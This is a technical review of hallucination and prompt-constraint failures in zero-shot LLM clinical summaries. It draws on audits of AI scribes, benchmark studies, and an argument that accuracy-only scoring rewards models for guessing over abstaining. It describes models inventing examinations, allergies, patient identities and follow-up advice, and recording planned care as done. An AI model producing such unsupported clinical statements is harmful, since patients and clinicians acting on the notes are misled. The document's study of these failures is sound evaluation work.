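# Hallucination and missed prompt constraints in zero-shot clinical summaries without reference reports

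## Clinical summaries with no reference report to compare against

A clinical summary condenses a medical record, or a conversation with a patient, for someone who has to act on it. Clinicians have long written these summaries themselves, but large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in response to written instructions, increasingly produce the first draft. Someone then has to check the quality of the drafts.

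Clinical summaries differ in scope, length and format. A visit note records one consultation, often in the SOAP order: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment, and plan. Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023) note in *ACI-BENCH*, which presents a public collection of 207 simulated consultations with notes, that no universal format exists. The same piece of history can appear under different headings in two hospitals. A hospital course covers a whole admission. Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, describes it as a lengthy paragraph that tells the story of the stay. A discharge summary contains that story and adds next steps, such as medication changes and follow-up appointments. The impression in a radiology report is far shorter and reduces the detailed findings to the few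 lines the referring doctor needs.

In zero-shot prompting, the model receives an instruction and the source to summarise (a transcript, notes or measurements), with no worked examples and no training on the task. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) used single-sentence instructions, one of which asked for a patient's question in 15 words or fewer. Physicians rated the machine summaries equal to an expert's in 45% of cases and better in 36%, but those summaries came from the best adapted models, which had seen examples or had further training. The result therefore does not show how well models perform with instructions alone.

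Prompts used in practice are usually longer. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, asked six models to extract from Russian-language records the information a radiologist would need to describe an abdominal CT scan, arrange it under five set headings, and leave out anything unrelated. Mehenni and Zouaq (2024), in *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries*, told their model to answer "N/A" when a note contained nothing on the topic. Each such rule about length, format, wording or content is a constraint.

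### Why nobody has written the reference

The standard way to grade a machine summary is to compare it with a reference report, a summary of the same source that an expert wrote or approved. Often no reference report exists. A hospital that creates a new kind of report has no earlier examples to use, and Borisov and colleagues had no ideal version of the radiologist's briefing for any of their 30 patients.

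Privacy concerns make many existing archives unavailable. Clinics do not routinely record consultations, and they cannot easily share the recordings they have. For *PriMock57*, Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues (2022) therefore hired seven clinicians and 57 actors to stage primary-care consultations, and the clinician wrote a note after each one. The obstacle is larger in Europe. Tannier, Abbara and colleagues (2026), in *PARHAF, a human-authored corpus of clinical reports for fictitious patients in French*, explain that removing names from a record does not make it anonymous, because someone might still re-identify the patient, so hospitals cannot freely distribute it.

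Their own solution shows how expensive clinician time is. They had 104 medical residents write 7,394 reports about fictitious patients, and budgeted up to €40 per report for 45 minutes of writing and a 15-minute review by a second doctor. At the maximum rate, pay alone would come to almost €296,000. The residents worked from short scenarios, but someone writing a reference summary has to read the source first, which ran from 2,000 to 4,600 words per patient in the Moscow study.

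Suitable data are even scarcer in some languages. European Portuguese has almost no public clinical text, according to *LusoClin* (Lopes and Félix, 2026), although some exists for Brazilian Portuguese. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (2026) describes a summarisation task with references in 15 languages, including Portuguese, but the sources are published case reports, whose style Tannier and colleagues call quite different from that of hospital records. Commissioning human judgements instead is not simple either. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) puts the cost of a substantial human evaluation at thousands of dollars and adds that annotators are hard to recruit.

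### What overlap scores measure

When a reference exists, researchers mostly score summaries against it with ROUGE or BERTScore. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a set of measures that count the units of text a machine summary shares with human-written ones. In the simplest version, the units are n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the machine's summary. Suppose the reference reads "no chest pain on exertion" and the machine writes "chest pain on exertion". Four of the reference's five words match, so recall is 0.8, and precision is 1.0 because all four of the machine's words match. F1, which combines the two, is 0.89 even though the machine's statement means the opposite of the reference.

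Word matching also fails in the other direction, by penalising paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the reference "people like foreign cars". Two older word-matching scores, BLEU and METEOR, rank "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarity of meaning. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. Each token in the reference then pairs with the most similar token in the candidate, similarity being the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the reference has *m* tokens with vectors *r*, and the candidate's tokens have vectors *c*, recall is the average similarity:

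$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,\cos(r_i, c_j)$$

Precision is the same calculation made from the candidate's side, and F1 combines precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues validated the score on machine translation and image captions. Clinical notes are a harder case because one short word can determine the finding.

Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues built a "note" by drawing 15 random sentences from each transcript. It reached a ROUGE-1 (single-word) F1 of 0.19 and a BERTScore of 0.78, against 0.17 and 0.80 for a neural summariser trained on news. A summariser further trained on 8,000 real consultations scored 0.31 on ROUGE-1, so the scores are not pure noise. They reflect how closely a text resembles a clinician's note, which does not establish that it is true. The reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* accordingly warns that ROUGE and BLEU may be insufficient in medicine,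 and *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* pairs its eight automated metrics with physician review.

Each of these scores compares a candidate text with a reference, so it can't be computed without one. The source is a poor substitute because a summary is supposed to differ from it. The average PriMock57 consultation has 1,489 words, so a 50-word summary could match at most about 3% of them, and the surest way to raise the score would be to copy more. Borisov and colleagues scored summaries against the source, obtained ROUGE-1 values between 0.29 and 0.38, and judged the metrics poorly suited to their task. Their radiologists had given the summaries 4.4 out of 5 on average for grammar and terminology but 3.26 for completeness, a difference that one overlap score cannot show. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (2025) reports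 that existing human-written discharge summaries also have very low ROUGE and BLEU scores against the notes that preceded them.

### Borrowed references

An evaluator without references could run the model on PriMock57 or ACI-Bench and score its summaries against the notes supplied with those datasets. This assumes that the notes are faithful to their transcripts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tested that assumption. For each consultation, an LLM listed every discrepancy between note and transcript, with instructions not to penalise valid paraphrase, and graded each one as minor or material. A discrepancy was material if it could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. The audit covered 53 of the 57 PriMock57 consultations and 45 of the 48 sampled from ACI-Bench; the rest had failed earlier checks.

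| | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Notes audited | 53 | 45 |
| Notes with a material discrepancy | 53 | 45 |
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| Material discrepancies by kind: | | |
| Missing fact | 310 | 185 |
| Error | 139 | 57 |
| Unsupported statement | 60 | 42 |
| Hedge turned into certainty | 57 | 36 |

The 100% figure should be treated with some caution, and Fox and colleagues themselves rely more on the density of discrepancies. A single model did the auditing under a strict rule, and PriMock57's notes are terse by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. Fox and colleagues report that the same method recovered 646 of 650 facts that human authors had listed for other consultations. This is good evidence that it overlooks little, but it doesn't rule out over-reporting, since the method listed 42.4 required facts per consultation where the human authors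 had listed 24.1. Some of the unsupported text in ACI-Bench is also deliberate. Yim and colleagues had annotators mark statements with no basis in the conversation for removal, but left some in place where cutting them would have damaged the note. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and no clinician from outside their team checked the list of discrepancies.

Excluding every missing fact still leaves about 4.8 material discrepancies per note in PriMock57 and 3.0 in ACI-Bench. Even if half of those were false alarms, a model that followed the transcript exactly would lose marks when scored against these notes, wherever the clinician departed from the transcript. Fox and colleagues reached the same conclusion and built their benchmark for omissions from repaired notes instead.

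Physicians' discharge summaries contain many facts that cannot be found in the earlier hospital notes, which makes them difficult to use as references. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) took 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a US database of de-identified intensive-care records, and used an LLM to split each physician's discharge summary into single facts and look for each one in the earlier notes. Only 18.8% of the 33,522 facts had identifiable support there, compared with roughly 65% of the facts in summaries that two models wrote from those notes. The unsupported physician facts may still be correct, since a doctor at discharge makes new decisions, talks to the patient and draws inferences that no earlier note contains. But a model that recovered every supported fact and added nothing would reproduce less than a fifth of the reference.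 Two of the word-overlap scores, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4, also tracked agreement on the unsupported facts more closely than agreement on the supported ones, so an evaluator who picks a model by ROUGE may be favouring the one that guesses more like a doctor. Using a different method, Adams had found a milder mismatch, with 40% of the medical terms in clinicians' hospital-course summaries absent from the source notes.

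### Two failures, and omission beside them

Without a reference report, an evaluator can still compare a summary with the source to find hallucinations and with the prompt to find missed constraints.

An unsupported statement, commonly called a hallucination, is a statement in the summary that the source contradicts or does not support, as judged by a stated review standard. The review standard is the written rule for what human or machine reviewers count as an error. The definition includes it because evaluators disagree about how much clinical inference a summary may contain. A constraint failure is a breach of an explicit rule in the prompt. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a summary can use every required heading and stay within every limit but report a drug nobody prescribed, or it can be accurate but twice the permitted length.

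An omission is a fact in the source that the summary should include but does not. It needs its own name because neither of the other checks will find it. A summary can be true in every sentence and follow every formal rule, yet leave out the decisive symptom. "Should" is also hard to define, because a summary is meant to leave some facts out.

An invented case shows how these fit together. A 34-year-old woman calls her doctor. For three days she has had burning when she urinates and has needed to go more often. She has no fever or back pain and is not pregnant. The doctor thinks a urinary tract infection is likely, prescribes nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for three days, and tells her to call back the same day if she develops a fever or back pain. Neither mentions allergies.

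The prompt reads: "Summarise this consultation in no more than 50 words. Use these four headings, in this order: History, Examination, Allergies, Plan. Use only information from the transcript. If the transcript contains nothing for a heading, write 'Not documented'." The model returns the text in the middle column.

| Heading | Model's output | Compared with transcript and prompt |
|---|---|---|
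| History | 34-year-old woman with a three-day history of burning when passing urine and of needing to pass urine more often than usual. She has had no fever and no back pain, and she is not pregnant. | Supported |
| Examination | Abdomen soft, with mild tenderness over the bladder. No tenderness over the kidneys. | Unsupported; should read "Not documented" |
| Allergies | Not documented | Correct |
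| Plan | Likely urinary tract infection. Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for three days. | Supported, but omits the advice to ring back |

The output has 62 words, or 66 with the headings, so it exceeds the limit either way. The invented examination is the more serious error. Nobody could have felt the patient's abdomen over the telephone, but a later reader would take the line for an observed finding. Fox and colleagues report that two of the three commercial AI scribes they audited also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. The line is both unsupported and a constraint failure, because the prompt specified what to write when the transcript lacked the information. If the model had written "No known drug allergies" under the third heading, it would have made the same two errors, and few readers would question such a routine phrase, even though an antibiotic appears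 on the next line.

Fixing one fault can also affect another. Replacing the examination with "Not documented" shortens the text to 51 words, still one over the limit, and restoring the advice to ring back lengthens it again.

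## How unsupported statements get into a summary

The invented examination in the telephone case reads like a line from a real visit note. Made-up text usually does, because a language model writes a summary one token at a time, without first collecting facts from the source, and chooses each token based on both the source and patterns it learned from other documents.

### Choosing the next token

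Call the input *x*: the instruction plus the transcript or notes. For each position *t* in the summary, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given *x* and the tokens it has already written. The software takes the most probable token, or draws one at random with the likelier tokens favoured, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole summary *y* of *T* tokens is the product of the steps:

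$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Developers set these probabilities by training the model on a very large collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. This objective does not distinguish a token that the source supports from one that merely fits the sentence. The difference hardly matters when the transcript contains "nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily", because the source and the patterns learned in training favour the same words. Those patterns have much more influence when the transcript omits such details.

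Suppose, with invented numbers, that findings followed 95 of every 100 "Examination" headings in the training text, and "Not documented" followed the other five. With no other information, a model would give findings a probability of about 0.95. A prompt that asks for "Not documented" lowers that probability, as does a transcript that is plainly a telephone call. In a good model they lower it a great deal, but they have to counteract a strong initial bias towards findings. If the model does write "Abdomen", it predicts the next word based on that one, and "soft" becomes likely, so one unsupported word can lead to a whole unsupported sentence.

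Chest X-ray reports provide a test of this account, because radiologists often compare a new image with an older one. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained a small model to write reports from single images. Its training reports, written by humans, contained phrases such as "new from prior exam", but the model never saw the prior exam. When tested, again without earlier images, it included words of comparison in 43.8% of 3,955 impressions and 22.9% of 2,668 findings sections. A second version, trained with earlier studies and other clinical context, included them in 25.8% of impressions and 10.7% of findings sections on the same test.

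The levels are uncertain because Kang and colleagues searched for 33 words, some of which, such as "increased", can describe a single image. The drop between versions is better evidence because both received the same inputs at test time, so the difference must come from what accompanied those words in training. These models were fine-tuned to describe images, not prompted to summarise notes, but physicians' discharge summaries also contain information that is missing from the notes before them, and a model trained on these summaries learns that this is normal.

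### Why models guess

A model could learn to write "Not documented" whenever the source lacks the information. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both main stages of development make this less likely.

Their first argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from the large text collection. They compare writing valid statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that errors in the second imply errors in the first:

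$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model's output is an error. Err with the subscript iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements misclassified when the model's own probabilities are used to sort an equal mix of valid and erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that would sound plausible, and δ is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, as they tend to after pretraining. Birthdays, for example, follow no predictable pattern, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so a model cannot sort true claims from false ones and the bound is high. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

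The second argument concerns what happens afterwards, when developers refine the model and compare it with others. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score this way. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

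$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. The same arithmetic applies to a hospital's own evaluation. An evaluator who awards completeness points for every heading with text under it, and takes none away for invention, will pick the model that guesses.

The birthday result is about facts that a model must recall. When a model summarises a source given in the prompt, each fact is either in that source or unavailable to the model. The argument fits the case of unavailable facts well, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, giving a model documents does not remove the reward for guessing when those documents lack the answer.

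A model can also misread information that the source does contain. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes such errors to a poor model, which a better one can replace, and not to missing information. In its example, one model asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" answered two or three in ten separate trials, while a related model that works through the letters counts them reliably. A summary is also not much like an exam question, because it makes many statements and its writer can leave out a doubtful detail without admitting ignorance. The paper's framework counts a response with even one falsehood as an error and doesn't measure how bad the error is.

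The argument has two further limits. Its lower bound covers only pretrained models, and Kalai and colleagues stress that a model that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise abstained would never hallucinate. Their case about scoring rests on a proof and a survey of benchmarks, with no experiment showing that a change in scoring made a model invent less. For clinical summaries, the argument gives a good reason why models fill gaps with specific answers, but it does much less to explain why they report planned care as having happened.

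### Gaps filled with specifics

The simplest way an unsupported statement gets into a summary is that the model fills in a missing detail. Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, asked small open models for one-paragraph summaries of 100 hospital discharge reports, using only an instruction. One report began "year old male", with no age given. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 wrote that the patient was 45. A number nearly always precedes those words, and 45 is a plausible age.

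The same thing happens with names. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which turn consultations into draft notes. In one recording the patient's name was inaudible, and a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

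A heading with no source material to go under it creates another kind of gap, because the layout signals that content should follow. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) isolated the effect of layout outside medicine by showing thirteen models a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and asking how people were reacting. Only the answer format changed. In free text, a model could write that there were no replies to judge from. One structured form allowed the answer "insufficient evidence", while a stricter form required a sentiment, a list of themes and a representative reaction. The table gives the share of answers from five of the models that invented a reaction.

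| Model | Free text | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form causes hallucination. GPT-5.5's results strongly support this, but most of the nine open models already invented reactions in free text, so the form could add little. The strict form also allows no honest answer, so a model that fills it in is partly just following instructions. Opus mostly avoided invention there by refusing to complete the form. The middle column is more worrying for anyone who plans to run an open model locally, because all nine invented a reaction in at least 60% of trials even when the form offered an honest option. Telling models not to infer sentiment didn't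 help four of the six he tested with required fields, though he ran only ten trials for each.

A second test, on support tickets for calls that had no transcript, is more like a clinical template. GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment from a closed list in all 20 trials. It never invented a customer quote, because the quotation field accepted any text and the model wrote that no quote was available. In a clinical template, a model can likewise report missing information under a free-text heading such as "Examination", but not in a smoking-status menu that offers only "current", "former" and "never".

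A model does not always invent content to fill a heading in a clinical note. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) compares a leading general model with a small model fine-tuned on clinical notes. The general model wrote an average of 3.44 placeholders such as "Not documented" per note. The small model wrote none, but this does not show that it invented the missing items. In the one pair of notes printed in full, it left them out, and both notes received a perfect score for factual accuracy.

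### Statements that distort the source

In the remaining routes, the source mentions the drug, test or device, but the summary changes its status. These errors are harder to spot than an invented name, because a reader who searches the transcript for the key word will find it.

Summaries often record a planned action as one that has already happened. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician was still arranging an electrocardiogram (ECG) with reception, but a scribe's note recorded it as performed in clinic that day. Only a few small words distinguish a plan from a completed action. Most sentences in a visit note report things that happened, so a model that gives those words too little weight is more likely to use the past tense.

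A summary can turn a possibility into a fact in the same way. In the invented telephone case, the doctor considered a urinary tract infection likely. If the summary had dropped "likely", it would have recorded a diagnosis that nobody had confirmed, and a tight word limit makes that word easy to drop. The scribes made a similar error when a clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as issued prescriptions.

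Spoken corrections can also lead to unsupported statements. One clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that immobilises the thumb, and immediately took it back, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The scribe treated the abandoned proposal as the final decision and wrote "Thumb spica applied". Summaries of written sources can contain similar reversals. Das and colleagues describe a patient whom the hospital monitored off antibiotics for more than 24 hours, but the model Falcon wrote in its summary that he received antibiotics for 24 hours.

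Finally, a model can introduce an unsupported statement by expanding an abbreviation incorrectly. In a list of bedside observations, "PE normal" refers to a physical examination, but in a discussion of breathlessness, PE usually means pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. A model that chooses the more common meaning could report that doctors had ruled out a clot when they had only examined the patient. The correct expansion sometimes depends on a department's habits, which are not in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases from their theory because the prompt and response alone are not enough to determine whether an error occurred. The scribe audit did not cover terminology errors, so it has no count of incorrect expansions.

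### A census of three commercial scribes

To measure how often these errors happen, Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through all three scribes in the summer of 2026. Of these, 57 were the PriMock57 recordings, 45 came from ACI-Bench, and the team wrote the other 40, most of them with deliberate traps. Scribe A produced notes in two templates, which brought the total to 565.

A language model first searched every note for errors twelve times, looking for one known type of failure in each of eleven passes and for anything else in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then checked each of those against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. A third model settled disagreements, leaving 618 findings.

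At least one of these findings appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). None of the scribes had a patient record to consult, whereas a product connected to hospital systems would often already have the patient's name and sex. The rate falls to 27.3% if invented identities are excluded, and to 24.8% if invented dates are excluded as well.

The table lists the seven most widespread types of failure, each of which occurred in ten or more consultations, and two less common types that match routes described above. "Critical" means that a language model, using a written rubric, judged that the error would plausibly change clinical action or safety.

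| Type of failure | Findings | Graded critical | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy or medication information missing or wrong | 111 | 96 | 33 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 79 | 34 |
| Stated working diagnosis left out | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Relative time turned into a calendar date | 44 | 12 | 17 |
| History from a remote consultation written as examination | 42 | 42 | 10 |
| Planned investigation recorded as done | 32 | 30 | 11 |
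| Details of symptoms invented or reversed | 28 | 19 | 12 |
| Alternatives recorded as issued prescriptions or orders | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Retracted device recorded as applied | 11 | 11 | 1 |

The largest group includes both omissions and false statements. One note left out the patient's answer to the clinician's question about allergies. Another listed half the prescribed dose of paracetamol, and a third listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. In the second group, a note called a man who gave his name as John Smith "a 32-year-old woman".

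Several passes could find the same error, and Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. For example, all 11 findings about the retracted splint came from one consultation and amount to about two errors. The headline rate avoids this problem because it counts notes, but it covers omissions as well as hallucinations. Omissions make up 143 of the findings (23.1%), including every dropped diagnosis. The rate also depends on which consultations were used, since 43.4% of notes on PriMock57 had failures compared with 28.3% on ACI-Bench, and it depends heavily on how strictly the reviewing models were told to judge.

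Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the panel had accepted. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. This suggests that the panel raises few false alarms, but the evidence is weakened by the clinicians also judging all 13 rejected candidates in the samples to be genuine errors. In total, they accepted 45 of 46 items. Either nearly all the items were real errors, in which case the panel discards many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected mistake. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

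The census is indirect evidence about zero-shot prompting, because the vendors do not publish their prompts and a commercial scribe may combine several models, extra training and automatic corrections. Two of the three products also worked from audio, so some errors may have started in speech recognition. For example, a mishearing probably turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an antihistamine. Scribe A received written transcripts, so mishearing by the product cannot explain its 128 findings, which include the retracted splint. Products in clinical use in 2026 still make these kinds of error, but an evaluator should not assume the same rate for a different model and prompt.

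### Where errors fall in an emergency note

An older study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), tested a zero-shot prompt by having GPT-4 write discharge summaries from the doctor's notes for 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. The prompt ended with the instruction "Do not include any additional information not present in the note." The researchers set GPT-4 to choose the most probable token at every step, so random sampling does not explain any unsupported statements in the summaries.

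Two emergency medicine residents reviewed each summary against the note. They found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries, inaccuracies in 10% and omissions in 47%. An error counted as an inaccuracy if the note contained the correct value, and as a hallucination if it did not. Both are unsupported statements, so between 42% and 52% of the summaries had at least one, depending on the overlap. GPT-3.5, the older model in the same study, hallucinated in 64% of its summaries. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, several generations before current models, so its percentages show what an early model did with a plain instruction and are a poor guide to what a 2026 model would do.

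The location of the errors is more likely to remain useful. Most hallucinations were in the plan or under other events of the visit, whereas omissions were most common in the physical examination. Of the 48 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues sorted by type, 24 concerned follow-up or advice about returning to hospital. GPT-4 added appointments with specialists who were not in the note, or warning signs that the doctor had not recorded. Much of this was appropriate for the diagnosis and looked like standard advice, as one would expect from a model that completes a plan with what plans usually contain. Because the advice is sensible, a clinician is likely to approve it, even though the summary falsely records that somebody gave it.

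Another 15 hallucinations filled gaps that de-identification software had left in the notes. A hospital summarising its own records will not have those gaps, but it will have others, such as unfinished fields and illegible scans. When Williams and colleagues excluded the redaction errors and the invented follow-up, the share of summaries with no error of any kind rose from 33% to 47%.

An emergency physician then scored the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7. Hallucinations averaged 0.42, lower than the 0.67 for omissions, because most hallucinations were harmless additions to a plan. In one that scored 6, GPT-4 completed a partly redacted diagnosis in the note as vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine.

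## Why models miss constraints, and how to write ones that can be checked

GPT-4 in the San Francisco study broke an explicit rule against adding information, and the model in the invented telephone case broke a similar rule and its word limit as well. Models miss different rules for different reasons, so it helps to sort constraints into four kinds:

- **Length:** how much the model may write.
- **Format:** how it arranges the text, such as headings and their order.
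- **Wording:** particular words it must use or avoid.
- **Content:** what the text may or must mean, such as "Use only information from the transcript".

Most tests of length, format and wording rules use general writing tasks, not clinical summaries. Many borrow from IFEval, a 2023 collection of about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check. These tests are good for understanding why models fail, but a clinic can't use them to determine how often its own prompt will fail.

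### Length: no word counter

A language model writes token by token, so it keeps no count of words and has to infer from the text so far how much room is left. Counting tokens would not give it the word count, because one word can be several tokens and the number varies by model. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini and Grok use five. Long, rare drug names probably split similarly.

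*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) compared three small models' estimates of their own output length with the true length, and the errors grew as the texts got longer. Llama 3.1 8B estimated word counts better than token counts, and it also kept to word limits better than to token limits. We would expect this correlation if poor counting causes the overruns, but it doesn't prove that cause.

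Models meet upper limits much more easily than exact lengths. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on tasks with lengths from 16 to 8,192 words and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it followed the length instruction. When the prompt demanded an exact length, 23 models averaged below 60. When it set only a maximum, 19 averaged above 90, since a model can meet a maximum by stopping early. These scores are not pass rates, because an answer that misses the exact length can still earn partial credit. For example, a 62-word answer to a request for exactly 50 words earns 62 points.

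Summarisation had the largest drop of the four tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested. Their sources were 10,000 to 15,000 words long, far longer than a typical consultation, and longer inputs lowered scores generally, so input length rather than the task may explain the drop. The way a prompt states the word limit also matters. For GPT-5-mini, *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) recommends an explicit, fairly low number with the unit "words", such as 25 or 50, and reports that requests for 100 or more words often fail.

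### Format: the end of the answer and the text around it

Models follow formatting rules less often when they also have another task to do. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added a second task to 90 IFEval prompts, each with one rule about form or wording. Without the second task, three models followed 86% to 89% of the rules. Adding a news article to summarise lowered compliance by 2 to 10 percentage points, and adding five arithmetic problems lowered it by 17 to 20.

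Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 50 points on required closing phrases and the other two models lost 17 each, although only six prompts tested each type of rule. Mittal suggests that the instruction loses influence as the model generates hundreds of tokens about something else. A model could likewise omit a last line that a clinical prompt requires, such as "Draft for clinician review".

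The drop probably overstates the problem for a single summary. Mittal read 187 failures in which the model had solved the added task correctly. In 44, the model wrote the required ending and then carried on with the second task, and in 51 it kept the format for one task but changed it for the other. Both kinds of failure require a second task, which a prompt for one visit note doesn't have. If a letter to the patient is also needed, requesting it in a separate prompt would avoid the difficulty.

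Models also add text that nobody requested. Developers train them on conversational answers that people rated highly, which often open with a polite line or close with a disclaimer. "Here is the summary:" is harmless in a chat, but in a note it uses up words and can break software that expects the first heading. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) found other extra text in essays by two Qwen models. In 43 responses, an essay that followed the rules was surrounded by leaked planning text or followed by a second copy of itself.

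### Wording and content: what the model can recognise as it writes

Mittal's results give little reason to worry about prohibiting single words, although common advice is to show a model what to write instead of telling it what to avoid. The models avoided forbidden words in 99% to 100% of cases and commas in every case, even when the prompt contained several other rules. Inclusion was less reliable, since o4-mini used required words only 77% of the time. The tests did not compare prohibitions with worked examples, which a zero-shot prompt lacks by definition.

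A ban on the word "unremarkable" may work better than a ban on invented examinations, probably because the model can recognise a banned word, or a comma, when it is about to write one. "Do not add information" restricts content, and an unsupported statement can be identified only by comparing it with the source. The model has to make that comparison while the patterns from its training favour a complete-looking note.

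Many clinical prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as an experienced family doctor. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) added the same checkable rules to prompts with and without a persona. The persona mainly made models less likely to follow rules that compete with the content the role encourages, and formatting did not break down generally. A doctor persona might therefore make a strict limit harder to keep, although the experiment used general role-play tasks.

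### Several constraints at once

A note is only compliant if it meets every rule. If constraint *i* has probability *pᵢ* of success and the constraints fail independently, the chance of meeting all *n* is the product. For five constraints, each met 95% of the time:

$$P(\text{all met}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i = 0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

If a model meets each of five constraints in 95% of notes, and failures are independent, about 77% of notes will meet all five. With ten such constraints, the figure falls to 60%. For 95% of notes to meet all five constraints, the model would have to meet each one about 99% of the time. These figures change if failures are not independent. With five constraints each met 95% of the time, 95% of notes would pass if the failures always fell on the same notes, and 75% would pass if no note had more than one failure.

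Rules can also make each other harder to follow. In Mittal's tests, compliance with both rules was 15 to 22 points lower for a word limit paired with a fixed number of bullet points than for the average pair of rules. A 50-word limit and four compulsory headings may conflict in a similar way.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models one to ten compatible instructions for the same writing tasks and tested whether multiplying the success rates for each instruction predicts how often a model follows all of them. For ten instructions, the prediction missed the true joint rate by 34 points on average when each instruction's rate was measured on its own, but by only 2 when the rates were measured with all ten present. Multiplying therefore works only with rates from the full prompt, which can be much lower. In a coding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a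 maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time alongside five others.

Newer models show the same decline. Eliav asked five of them to write short essays and follow 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word range, an exact closing sentence and a paragraph count. The rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that met every rule.

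| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

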